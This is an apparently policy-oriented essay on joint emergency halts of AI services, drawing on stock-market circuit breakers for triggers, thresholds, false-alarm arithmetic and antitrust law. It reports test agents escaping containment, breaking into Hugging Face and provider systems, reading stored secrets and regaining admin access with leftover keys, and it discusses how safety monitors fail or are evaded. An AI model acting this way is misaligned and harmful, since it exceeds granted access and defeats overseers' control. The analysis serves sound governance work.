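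A halt that covered internal tests might have prevented some later damage. OpenAI's agents were still active on 19 July, when they gained administrator control of part of the company's research systems. The agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems during the wider episode, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The account of 19 July comes largely from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident independently at OpenAI's request, but they covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

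Even that wider halt would have been difficult to carry out. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still in use on 29 July. The halt would also have needed a clean-up, because stopping the agents did not remove what they had built. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key and code from the earlier activity in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access.

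A halt would also have hindered some defenders. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and then to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. It first tried hosted models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A halt of hosted services would therefore have had little effect on this analysis, but other defenders might have lost hosted models that were working for them. If the attacker was using an open-weight model, as Hugging Face thought possible, the halt would have hindered those defenders without affecting the attacker.

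A request to search records would have been much less disruptive than a joint halt. Hugging Face could have given every provider the addresses and account names in its evidence and asked each to search its records for them, including records of internal tests. Hugging Face may not have had all the relevant evidence by 16 July. Still, OpenAI made the connection within about a day of the alert that caused it to look.

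OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to stop alone, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. After an alert on 27 June, its staff found agents using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The staff on duty saw part of the danger but misjudged it, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Stopping it would have turned away no customers, so the fear of losing business to rivals, which a joint halt is meant to remove, is a poor explanation for this failure.

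There was a better case for stopping together after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during testing. The faults may have differed in detail, but several companies were evidently testing models in environments that failed to contain them. They could have paused their riskiest cybersecurity tests together, and each company could have resumed once it had checked its own environment. The pause would not have interrupted service to customers, but a scheme that covered only AI services sold to the public would not have applied to these tests.

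### When tracing the source takes too long

Providers won't always have time to search their records. Suppose an attack is under way and one of five providers, each equally likely, is running the agents behind it. Suppose also that the attack visibly stops when that provider suspends its service.

If five providers are equally likely to be the source of an attack and suspend service in turn for an hour each, they will find the source on the third attempt on average. The attack will run for two hours before that attempt, and customers will lose three provider-hours of service in total. If all five stop together for an hour, the attack ends at once and customers lose five provider-hours. The joint halt therefore shortens the attack by two hours on average but increases the lost service by two provider-hours. With *n* providers, both differences are (*n* − 1)/2.

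On these assumptions, a joint halt is better than stopping providers in turn if an hour of the attack does more harm than an hour without one provider. An attack that was shutting down hospitals would probably meet that condition. The Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet it on 16 July, because by then the attack on the company was over.

The calculation slightly overstates the case for a joint halt. Stopping every provider doesn't reveal which one was the source, so the providers would have to search their records before reopening, or reopen one at a time. Agents might also stop acting for an hour and mislead the investigators. If the source is an open-weight model running on someone's own computers, either method cuts off all five providers' customers without stopping the attack.

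### A slow loss of control

Suppose companies hand a few more decisions to AI agents each month, and their staff gradually stop checking the results. After some years, nobody may be able to take the work back, even though no single day looked like an emergency.

Pricing software is a small commercial example of harm that no single event marks. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. A circuit breaker designed to trip on a sudden one-day jump could easily have missed a gradual rise.

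Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. Because such a system may have no clear moment of arrival, they would watch for trends as well as set thresholds. Overseers could track how difficult the tasks are that groups of agents can solve, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents are forming.

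A joint halt is a poor response to gradually increasing dependence on AI agents, even if the overseers notice it. Unlike a cascade, dependence doesn't subside when activity pauses, and the same companies will need the same agents when service resumes. Halting also becomes more disruptive as more people rely on the service. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that restricting or withdrawing a model is an effective response to gradual harms. Limiting what agents may decide, or slowing development, would address the cause more directly.

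A short, scheduled suspension might still be useful as a drill. An organisation could find out whether it can do its essential work for an hour without agents, which would give it some indication of how much control it has left.

### Proposals that borrow from trading halts

O'Brien and colleagues cited financial circuit breakers as a precedent for shutting down AI models in an emergency. Their plan is designed for a single company and uses automatic limits where human decisions would be too slow. Companies had already withdrawn models on their own. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. The plan involves other companies mainly by having them share information and, after serious incidents, agree on limits. It leaves open whether a company must tell rivals about a danger that their models may share.

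The same paper suggests another way to reduce the cost of stopping alone. AI companies could form a mutual insurance pool, like those in shipping, to cover part of a member's losses when it has to withdraw a model. In the earlier example, the provider expected to lose 2,000 by carrying on and 2,400 by stopping alone, so a payment of just over 400 would make stopping alone worthwhile. The pool would need rules to prevent companies from joining only when they expected to claim.

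Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, also from 2023, involves rivals earlier. When one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, other developers would also pause some of their work. The plan is closer to a joint halt, but it mainly covers research and development, so it is less useful when a service is already causing harm.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for markets in which agents trade with one another. The response would escalate with the seriousness of the problem. The market could make transactions more expensive or limit requests from particular fast-moving agents, and in the most serious cases it could pause all non-essential agent activity. Full operation would resume after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

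Reid and colleagues describe a similar range of responses for settings where agents from several organisations interact under agreed rules. Stock exchanges publish their triggers, but Reid and colleagues would hide theirs from participants so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would stop it | Warning signs | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Some or all access to one company's model | The company, sometimes automatically | Evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen; a sudden rise in faulty answers | Companies have withdrawn models alone |
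| Alaga and Schuett | Some research and development at several companies | The developers | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Proposal |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Agents in a market, from a few to all non-essential activity | Automatic controls in the market | Volatility; a rapid rise in transactions between agents; one group taking an unusual share of resources; the rate at which new tools appear | Proposal for future networks |
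| Reid and colleagues | Agents using a shared resource or marketplace | The shared platform | Total use above a limit; prices moving together; bids that reinforce one another; matching changes in supply or demand | Proposal |

None of the four proposals would have every AI provider suspend the same running service. The two for networks of agents come closest to the stock-market rule, because one set of controls can bind every participant. But those controls work only while the agents stay where they apply. Tomašev and colleagues would separate their market from the open internet, allowing only monitored connections. OpenAI had also tried to isolate its test agents, but they escaped through software it had provided for installing packages. A circuit breaker inside a market couldn't stop escaped agents, so their provider would still need its own way to stop them.

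## Choosing the trigger and setting its threshold

A joint halt needs a signal that every provider has agreed in advance to obey. Stock exchanges have used the level of a share index since 1988. They have changed the threshold three times, twice after a day when the old one was clearly set at the wrong level. AI providers would also need a threshold, but they have no index to base it on.

### Why exchanges watch an index

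The MWCB Working Group compared the S&P 500 with eight alternatives. The Dow's thirty companies are too few to represent the market. The Nasdaq 100 leaves out companies listed on other exchanges. The Wilshire 5000 covers about 3,500 companies, but it is less familiar to traders and less closely tied to the products they trade. A very broad index is also likely to include more shares that have stopped trading, while shares in the S&P 500 almost always open the day with a trade.

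Futures and funds based on the S&P 500 did about as well as the index on most of these measures. The Working Group still rejected them, because a burst of orders can briefly distort the price of any single product. On 21 December 2020, such a burst pushed the price of a large S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. If that fund had been the trigger, a large enough drop of this kind could have stopped the whole market. To lower the index itself by 7%, someone would have to push down the prices of hundreds of companies.

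The index is also closely tied to those futures and funds, so a fall in it is a good indicator of trouble across all three markets. Its owner, S&P Dow Jones Indices, publishes the method for calculating the index and updates its value every second during the trading day. The system that distributes share prices compares each value with that day's thresholds and sends every exchange a message when the index crosses one.

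Even this measure can be late. It uses the previous day's closing price for each company until that company's shares trade, and some shares on NYSE take minutes to open because people still handle part of the opening auction. Connault (2020), who worked at the exchange operator IEX, studied the first halt of March 2020. An S&P 500 fund was already down 7% at about 9:10 a.m., before the main session. The index opened at 9:30 down only 3.6% and took more than four minutes to reach 7%. Connault estimated that the index would have triggered the halt in the first second if it had used current prices for all its companies.

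### How the thresholds changed

| Approved | Index | Thresholds | Size of fall when approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 12% and 19% |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points | 5.4% and 8.5% |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | The same |
| May 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | The same |

The first thresholds were fixed numbers of points, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could trigger a halt. A 250-point fall is 12% of an index at about 2,100 but only 4.5% at about 5,600, roughly the Dow's level in July 1996. The officials who proposed the thresholds expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20%, but the exchanges left them unchanged for more than eight years.

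By November 1996, the two thresholds had shrunk to 4.1% and 6.6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised them two months later, but only to 5.4% and 8.5%, less than half their original size. The Dow kept rising, and by October 1997 the first threshold had fallen again, to about 4.5%.

### Two days that showed the thresholds were wrong

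On 27 October 1997, worries about Asian economies pushed American share prices down. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was 350 points below its previous close, and the markets for shares, options and index futures stopped for 30 minutes. This was the first market-wide halt under the 1988 rules. Trading resumed at 3:06, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen another 200 points. That triggered the second halt, which was due to last an hour, but only half an hour of trading remained, so the markets closed for the day.

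The first halt came after a fall of 4.54%. The SEC staff's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) points out that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The staff's interviews with traders are better evidence that the threshold was too low, since 11 days in half a century is not very many. All the firms interviewed thought trading should have continued. None reported panic selling by customers or a shortage of cash, and most just waited for the halt to end. The staff called the halt "benign but of little utility".

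Trading firms have an interest in keeping markets open, but the SEC staff's data also showed fairly orderly trading. The early close was more harmful than the first halt. One firm lost more than $1 million because it couldn't close an options position in time, and the losses could have been severe if many options had been expiring that day. Some traders may also have sold faster to get out before the second halt, a rush known as the magnet effect. The next day the Dow rose 4.71%.

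If the exchanges had kept the first threshold at 12%, it would have been about 926 points that day. The Dow fell 554 points in total, so trading would not have stopped.

In April 1998 the exchanges replaced points with percentages and began recalculating the levels every quarter. To avoid another early close like the one in 1997, they also stopped applying the first level after 2:30 p.m. Both changes mattered in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10% threshold. Its steepest part also began at 2:32, after the cutoff, so even a 15% fall would not have stopped trading.

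The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendments No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2012) introduced the current thresholds. The exchanges now recalculate them every day, and the first two levels apply until 3:25 p.m. The halts are also shorter, because faster communications let traders assess the situation in 15 minutes. Measured by the Dow, a 7% threshold would have halted trading in 2010 but not at 2:36 p.m. in 1997.

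The exchanges could check these numbers against decades of market data. The MWCB Working Group found that the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021, or roughly one trading day in 900. Four of the 16 were the days of the March 2020 halts. An advisory subcommittee had suggested in 2016 returning the first threshold to 10%, but the Working Group saw no need after studying those four days.

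A fall in the index is only a rough sign of the danger that worries regulators. The SEC staff wanted to reserve halts for falls steep enough to exhaust the supply of buyers and force exchanges to close haphazardly. The Dow fell to its halt threshold in 1997 while buyers were still available, but it did not fall that far in 2010, when a few shares traded for a penny.

AI thresholds could become too sensitive, as the point thresholds did. Suppose providers normally block 1,000 requests a day for help with breaking into computers, and they agree to suspend service if the number reaches 10,000. If AI use doubled every year and the proportion of such requests stayed the same, providers would block 16,000 on an ordinary day after four years, so the halt would never end.

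A threshold expressed as a percentage of all requests would avoid this. However, a threshold based on the increase over recent weeks could miss misuse that grows slowly, because the normal level would rise along with it. A threshold for deaths or injuries shouldn't rise with use, since a death matters just as much when the service has more customers. The long delay before 1997 also suggests that any adjustment should happen automatically rather than depend on a promise to review the number.

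### What AI providers could measure

The table compares four possible triggers with the share index.

| Trigger | Speed | Openness to manipulation | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | Every second | Low: someone would have to move hundreds of prices | Fairly close |
| Reported harm | Days or weeks | Companies can delay reports; outsiders can send false ones | Close, but the harm has already happened |
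| Unusual agent activity | Seconds or minutes | High: attackers can create a surge or stay below the threshold | Uncertain: a popular new product may look similar |
| Test results | Days or weeks | A company can train its model for the test | Shows what a model can do, whether or not anyone is misusing it |
| Confirmed flaw in shared software | Often days | Low, if other companies can reproduce the flaw | Close for companies that use the software, once attackers know of the flaw |

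Of the four triggers, only unusual agent activity can be measured almost as quickly as a stock index. Providers could count agents' attempts to reach forbidden systems, or messages that copy themselves from one agent to another. But a high count may be harmless. A security company testing its own defences could produce thousands of attempts in an hour.

Exchanges had a similar problem with their first single-share circuit breakers. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, mistaken trades set some of them off because the rule reacted to a single trade outside the limit. The price bands and 15-second wait that replaced them guard against this. Similarly, an AI trigger could require unusual activity to last a few minutes and appear at several providers. This would make it harder for a single customer to halt all the services, though an attacker with accounts at all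 the large providers might still manage it.

Adding up activity across providers would produce something like a market index, but the companies would have to count the same things in the same way and share figures that would be useful to their rivals. The threshold would probably have to stay secret, as Reid and colleagues propose for agent networks.

Test results are more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for deciding whether to interrupt a service. A model that could break into a company's network on Monday can probably still do so on Friday, so the result gives no reason to stop on one day rather than another. Tests could still help set the threshold for a faster signal. If they show that a model can carry out a break-in without human help, providers have good reason to react to a smaller burst of suspicious activity from it.

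A flaw in shared software is either confirmed or not, so this trigger needs no numerical threshold. But confirmation can take days, as it did with the Artifactory flaw. The trigger is also hard to automate, because someone has to decide whether the flaw is serious enough and whether attackers are using it.

In comments that the SEC order summarises, James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, suggested two other triggers, the speed of the fall in prices and a serious failure in market data. A data-failure trigger may matter more for AI than for shares, because agents that break into a provider's systems could also disable the monitor. Providers would have to agree beforehand whether a missing signal counts as an alarm.

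### Counting the providers that have already stopped

In the same consultation, the trade association SIFMA also proposed halting the whole market when enough individual shares had stopped trading or become stuck at their lower price limits. One version required this to affect 25 companies in the S&P 500 that together made up 10% of the index by value. The index is hard to calculate accurately when many of its shares aren't trading, so this rule might work when the main one doesn't. NYSE's owner replied that it was too early to choose a number, and the SEC approved the rules without one.

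SIFMA's trigger would not have helped on any of the four days when the market halted in March 2020. According to the MWCB Working Group, trading had paused in three S&P 500 shares before the halt on 9 March, in one before the halt on 18 March, and in none before the other two. The Working Group accepted, however, that a future crisis could begin with many single-share pauses.

An AI version might start a joint halt when two of the five largest providers have suspended the same function for safety reasons within a day. This trigger would be harder to manipulate than a count of suspicious requests, because suspending a service costs money and few companies would do it just to set off a halt. A worried provider might also stop sooner if it knew that its rivals could soon have to follow.

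The rule would need to exclude ordinary breakdowns, as exchanges do when they separate operational halts from regulatory ones. Otherwise, a provider whose computers had failed would have a reason to call the failure a safety stop, to force its rivals to close too. The rule would also not reduce the first provider's reluctance to stop when nobody else seems likely to join it.

### Why reported harm arrives too late

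Laws and codes on AI already require companies to report some serious incidents, so a designer might consider using those reports as the trigger. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Counsel Stack, a legal database, has the full text of the reporting section.

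The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents. The shortest is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the two days start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and a reasonable suspicion that its model was responsible is enough. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

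| Source of the signal | Time allowed | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1 second between values | Continuous during the trading day |
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The company becomes aware |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |

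Reporting deadlines such as the two-day one are maximums, and a company can report much faster, but noticing the incident may take longer than the deadline itself. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's concern that early signs of an incident are often scattered across different records and may be gone by the time a provider learns what happened. A company that keeps poor records may therefore discover an incident late and still meet the deadline.

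In the Hugging Face intrusion, the delay in noticing mattered much more than the disclosure deadline. OpenAI discovered its involvement a week after the agents had lost access and disclosed it the next day, well within either a five-day or a 15-day deadline.

SB 53 might not have required a report about an attack of this kind. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the intrusion physically hurt anyone. The law also covers catastrophic risks that materialise, but an analysis for the California Assembly puts the threshold for those at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Thresholds this high make false alarms less likely, but a joint halt would ideally begin before anybody died.

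Secrecy is another obstacle. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the governor, lawmakers, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reporting section doesn't provide for sending them to rival providers. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary once a year from 2027. An AI provider would have to wait for an official to tell it that the trigger had been reached, whereas an exchange can see the index for itself.

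Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53, which could bring in evidence that a company had missed or preferred not to report. But if every report counted towards an automatic halt, a few hundred people could try to shut down AI services by filling in a form. Somebody would have to take the time to check the reports before they counted.

Reported harm is therefore better for extending a halt that a faster signal has started. If hospitals confirm during a short halt that an AI-driven attack has damaged their systems, providers have a much stronger reason to keep their services suspended than they had at the start.

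### The false-alarm problem

A faster signal would probably be less reliable. Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real emergencies are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency occurs on 1 day in 1,000, and that a monitor catches 90% of emergencies but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe days. It would raise about 11 false alarms for every true one.

Over 100,000 days there will be 100 emergencies. The monitor will detect 90 of them and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 safe days, so about 8% of its 1,089 alarms will be real. If every alarm stopped every provider, the whole industry would shut down between three and four times a year when there was no emergency.

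The same calculation works for any monitor. Let *p* be the chance of an emergency on a given day, *s* the share of emergencies the monitor catches, and *f* the share of safe days on which it raises an alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on *f*. Catching every emergency would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate on safe days from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

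Requiring two monitors to agree is another way to reduce false alarms. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, both will raise a false alarm on only 1% of 1% of safe days, or about 10 in 100,000. But both will detect only 90% of 90% of emergencies, or 81%, so the number missed nearly doubles, from 10 in 100 to 19.

| What starts the halt | Emergencies caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 days | Alarms that are real |
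|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Either of two monitors | 99 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both of two monitors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Any two of three monitors | 97 | 30 | 77% |

Adding a third monitor and requiring any two to agree improves the result considerably. This scheme catches more emergencies than a single monitor does and raises about one false alarm every nine years. If five providers each had their own monitor and any one monitor could stop the whole industry, a false alarm would occur on nearly 5% of safe days, or about 18 times a year.

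The best choice depends on how much harm a halt does. With one monitor there are about 11 false alarms for every real one, so halting is worthwhile only if a justified halt prevents more than 11 times the harm that a needless one causes. A 15-minute halt that cuts off agents' tools could meet that condition, but a two-week shutdown is much less likely to. Providers could let one monitor start a short, narrow halt and require an alarm from a second monitor before extending it, much as exchanges close for the day only after a 20% fall.

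All these results depend on the guess that emergencies come on 1 day in 1,000. If they come on 1 day in 10,000, less than 1% of a single monitor's alarms will be real, and most alarms that two monitors agree on will be false. Exchanges could use decades of daily prices to estimate how often the market would cross their threshold. AI providers have no comparable record, so they could run the monitors for a year or two without stopping any services and publish what each rule would have done. Even two years might contain no real emergency, but providers would learn how many false alarms to expect.

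### When two monitors make the same mistake

The figure of 89% holds only if the monitors' errors are independent. Suppose that when one monitor raises a false alarm, the other also does so 20% of the time instead of 1%. False joint alarms then rise from 10 to about 200 in 100,000 days. If the monitors still catch 81 emergencies together, the share of joint alarms that are real falls to about 29%.

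Monitors at different companies could easily raise false alarms at the same time. They may use the same activity records, or rely on the same language model to judge whether a request looks dangerous. A popular new agent may trigger false alarms in both on the day of its release. If people review the alarms, reviewers at one company may be more likely to see an emergency once they hear that reviewers at another have seen one. Monitors can also miss the same emergency, because an attacker who has learned to evade one monitor may also evade a similar one.

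Several copies of a system can still share a weakness. The owner of the S&P 500 calculates the index separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London and compares the results, so a fire in one building wouldn't stop the index. Yet the MWCB Working Group called this arrangement a "single point of failure", because one company ran all three, and recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index as well. A second organisation using the same method wouldn't have prevented the delay on 9 March 2020, because it would have used the same old prices.

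Monitors that draw on different evidence are more likely to be independent. For example, a provider can see what its agents request, while a company under attack can see what reaches its computers.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had one of these views in July 2026, but OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had removed the intruders. A rule that required two alarms on the same day would have missed the connection. Allowing up to a week between alarms would have caught it, but with the monitors in the example, it would also raise the chance that a false alarm is matched with another false alarm from 1% to about 14%.

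## Deciding who may order the halt and under what law

An alarm can halt AI services together only if every provider has to obey it. American exchanges must stop trading automatically when a stock index falls far enough, and officials can order a halt in emergencies that the automatic rule misses. AI providers have no such rule, and if they agreed among themselves to create one, their customers could sue them for it.

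### How the exchanges' rule became binding

The 7% threshold is set in the stock exchanges' own circuit-breaker rules, which match, and not in an act of Congress. Each exchange writes the rules for its members, but it generally has to file a change to its circuit-breaker rule with the SEC, which publishes the change for comment and then approves or rejects it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers, has a matching rule for trades made away from exchanges. Without it, trading could move off the exchanges during a halt. If an exchange refused to adopt the circuit-breaker rule, the SEC could amend the exchange's rules itself.

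The pauses in single shares have a different legal basis. The Securities Exchange Act allows the SEC to authorise or require exchanges to act jointly, and the exchanges run these pauses under Limit Up-Limit Down, a joint plan that the SEC approved.

The CFTC regulates futures exchanges, which can put most new rules into effect by certifying that the rules comply with the law. A halt across shares and futures therefore depends on two regulators and on many companies keeping their rules consistent. The Brady panel wanted one agency to coordinate issues that cross markets, and thought the Federal Reserve was well suited to the job. Congress left the two regulators separate. That may partly explain why the overnight limit on futures still didn't match the 7% threshold for shares in March 2020.

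AI providers could copy either arrangement by adopting matching rules at each company or a single joint plan. Either way, a regulator would need the power to approve the rules and impose them on a company that refused.

### When officials decide instead

Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act gives the SEC its emergency powers. It can suspend trading in one share for up to ten business days on its own authority. It can also suspend all share trading for up to 90 days, but only if it notifies the President and he replies that he does not disapprove. In an emergency, it can change or suspend market rules for up to ten business days and extend that period to a total of no more than 30 calendar days. The President can end a full suspension or an emergency order early.

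The SEC has rarely used these powers on the whole market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the exchanges themselves decided, in consultation with officials, to stay closed for four trading days. The SEC used its emergency power to relax some rules for the reopening, such as the limits on companies buying back their own shares.

An official can respond to a danger before it shows up in any index. In January 1980, President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, and the CFTC suspended futures trading in wheat, corn, soybeans and related products for two days. A price trigger would not have stopped trading until prices had collapsed.

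Officials also make mistakes under pressure. In September 2008 the SEC banned short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, in 799 financial companies. The ban lasted almost three weeks. That December the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that with hindsight the commission would not do it again.

Even the possibility that an official will halt trading can do damage. During the crash of October 1987, news services reported that the SEC's chairman, David Ruder, might at some point discuss a very brief halt with the NYSE. The SEC soon denied that it was discussing one, but some traders may already have sold faster for fear of being locked in. An automatic rule can also cause a rush to sell, as the exchanges learned in 1997, but traders know its threshold and don't have to guess whether an official will order a halt.

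The case for having an official order the halt is stronger for AI than for shares, because AI providers have no trusted number to put in an automatic rule. But an attack can do a lot of damage while officials consult one another. An automatic rule could therefore start a short halt, and an official could decide whether to extend it. The official would also need the power to start a halt when something happens that nobody thought to measure.

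### Why exchanges can stop together without breaking antitrust law

Agreements among competitors to stop selling usually raise antitrust concerns. Two Supreme Court decisions help explain why exchanges face little antitrust risk when they halt trading together, although neither was about trading halts.

In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that the exchange's members charged, which would have been price-fixing in most industries. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise commission rates and the SEC had actively used it. Applying antitrust law as well would have interfered with that supervision.

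In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), buyers of newly issued shares claimed that the investment banks selling the shares had jointly forced them to pay more, for example by making them promise to buy further shares later at higher prices. The Court dismissed the case after considering whether a regulator had power over the conduct and had used it, whether antitrust law might conflict with the regulator's decisions, and whether the conduct was central to the market it regulated.

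A market-wide halt does well on all four points, but a joint halt by AI providers would fail at the start because no regulator supervises such halts.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court applied antitrust law to an exchange decision that the SEC had no power to review. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two securities firms in Texas, without giving the firms a hearing or telling them why. AI providers that jointly cut off a suspicious customer would be doing something rather similar.

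### The antitrust risk for AI providers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal regardless of justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause in AI development this way, because it takes the form of an agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products. Suspending a running service looks like an even clearer limit on output, since customers are already paying for it.

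Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Some differences might help AI providers. The engineers' ban was permanent and kept prices up, while a joint halt might last 15 minutes and follow a published trigger. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before any court agrees. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

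Alaga and Schuett's plan for pausing after a failed safety test has four versions. Felstead assesses the risk of the first three, and his preferred solution resembles the fourth.

| Version | How developers would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreement | Developers promise one another to pause under set conditions | High: a court could treat it as a limit on output |
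| Shared auditor | Each contracts separately with one auditor, which tests models and triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges developers to run tests and pause | Mostly removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that make a pause effective also increase the legal risk. A promise to stop, a duty to notify rivals, checks on compliance and a penalty for carrying on all help to prove that an agreement exists. In the earlier example with two providers, each would keep its service open unless it faced a penalty of more than 400. Writing that penalty into a contract would remove the incentive to stay open, but it would also give a plaintiff strong evidence of an agreement.

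The trigger based on how many providers have already stopped has the same difficulty. A company that sees two rivals suspend a function and then decides to follow them faces fairly little legal risk, but if the five largest companies promise in advance to suspend it whenever any two of them do, they have made an agreement.

Official clearance is too slow for an emergency. Just Security reports that advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission and business reviews by the Justice Department often take months. The two agencies had also withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination they would allow. The delay matters less for a halt designed in advance, since providers could seek clearance for the rule long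 before they needed it. The exchanges' rules also went through review in advance.

### The proposed exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about serious AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and people losing the ability to shut a system down. The bill would therefore cover a joint halt of running services if the danger was serious enough.

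Companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice before they acted, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill doesn't require them to wait for approval, which would suit an emergency. But it is unclear whether they could file one notice for a standing agreement with an automatic trigger. Such a notice could hardly describe an attack that happened a year later, and waiting to write one until an attack was under way would delay the halt.

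Even with this protection, companies could be sued and would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. A provider that used its idle chips to train its next model during the halt might have trouble meeting that test. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

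The exchanges' arrangement is more open than the one in the Senate bill. The SEC publishes a proposed circuit-breaker rule, and anyone can object before it takes effect. The Senate bill would keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might learn of an agreement only when their service stopped. The companies could publish the terms of a standing agreement and still, for good reason, withhold the details of any weakness that attackers could use.

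The Senate bill and a House version both date from 23 July 2026. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Representative Bob Latta offered a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. No exemption appears to have become law by early December, and OpenAI's question to lawmakers in late November suggests the matter was still open.

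### Existing powers to stop AI

If a government orders the halt, providers don't need an agreement. Perez's survey of forty governance instruments is the best guide to what governments can already order. It found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. He counted powers for officials, duties on companies, and requirements to build a means of stopping into the system. He left out laws on activities that happen to use AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey understates what a determined regulator could do.

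| Law | Who may order or must carry out a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission may make a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model; a business using a high-risk system must suspend its own use | The Commission considers it necessary; the business has reason to see a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse |
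| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | After an investigation finds a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must act, and state agencies may require a temporary suspension | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators may order a service suspended | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |
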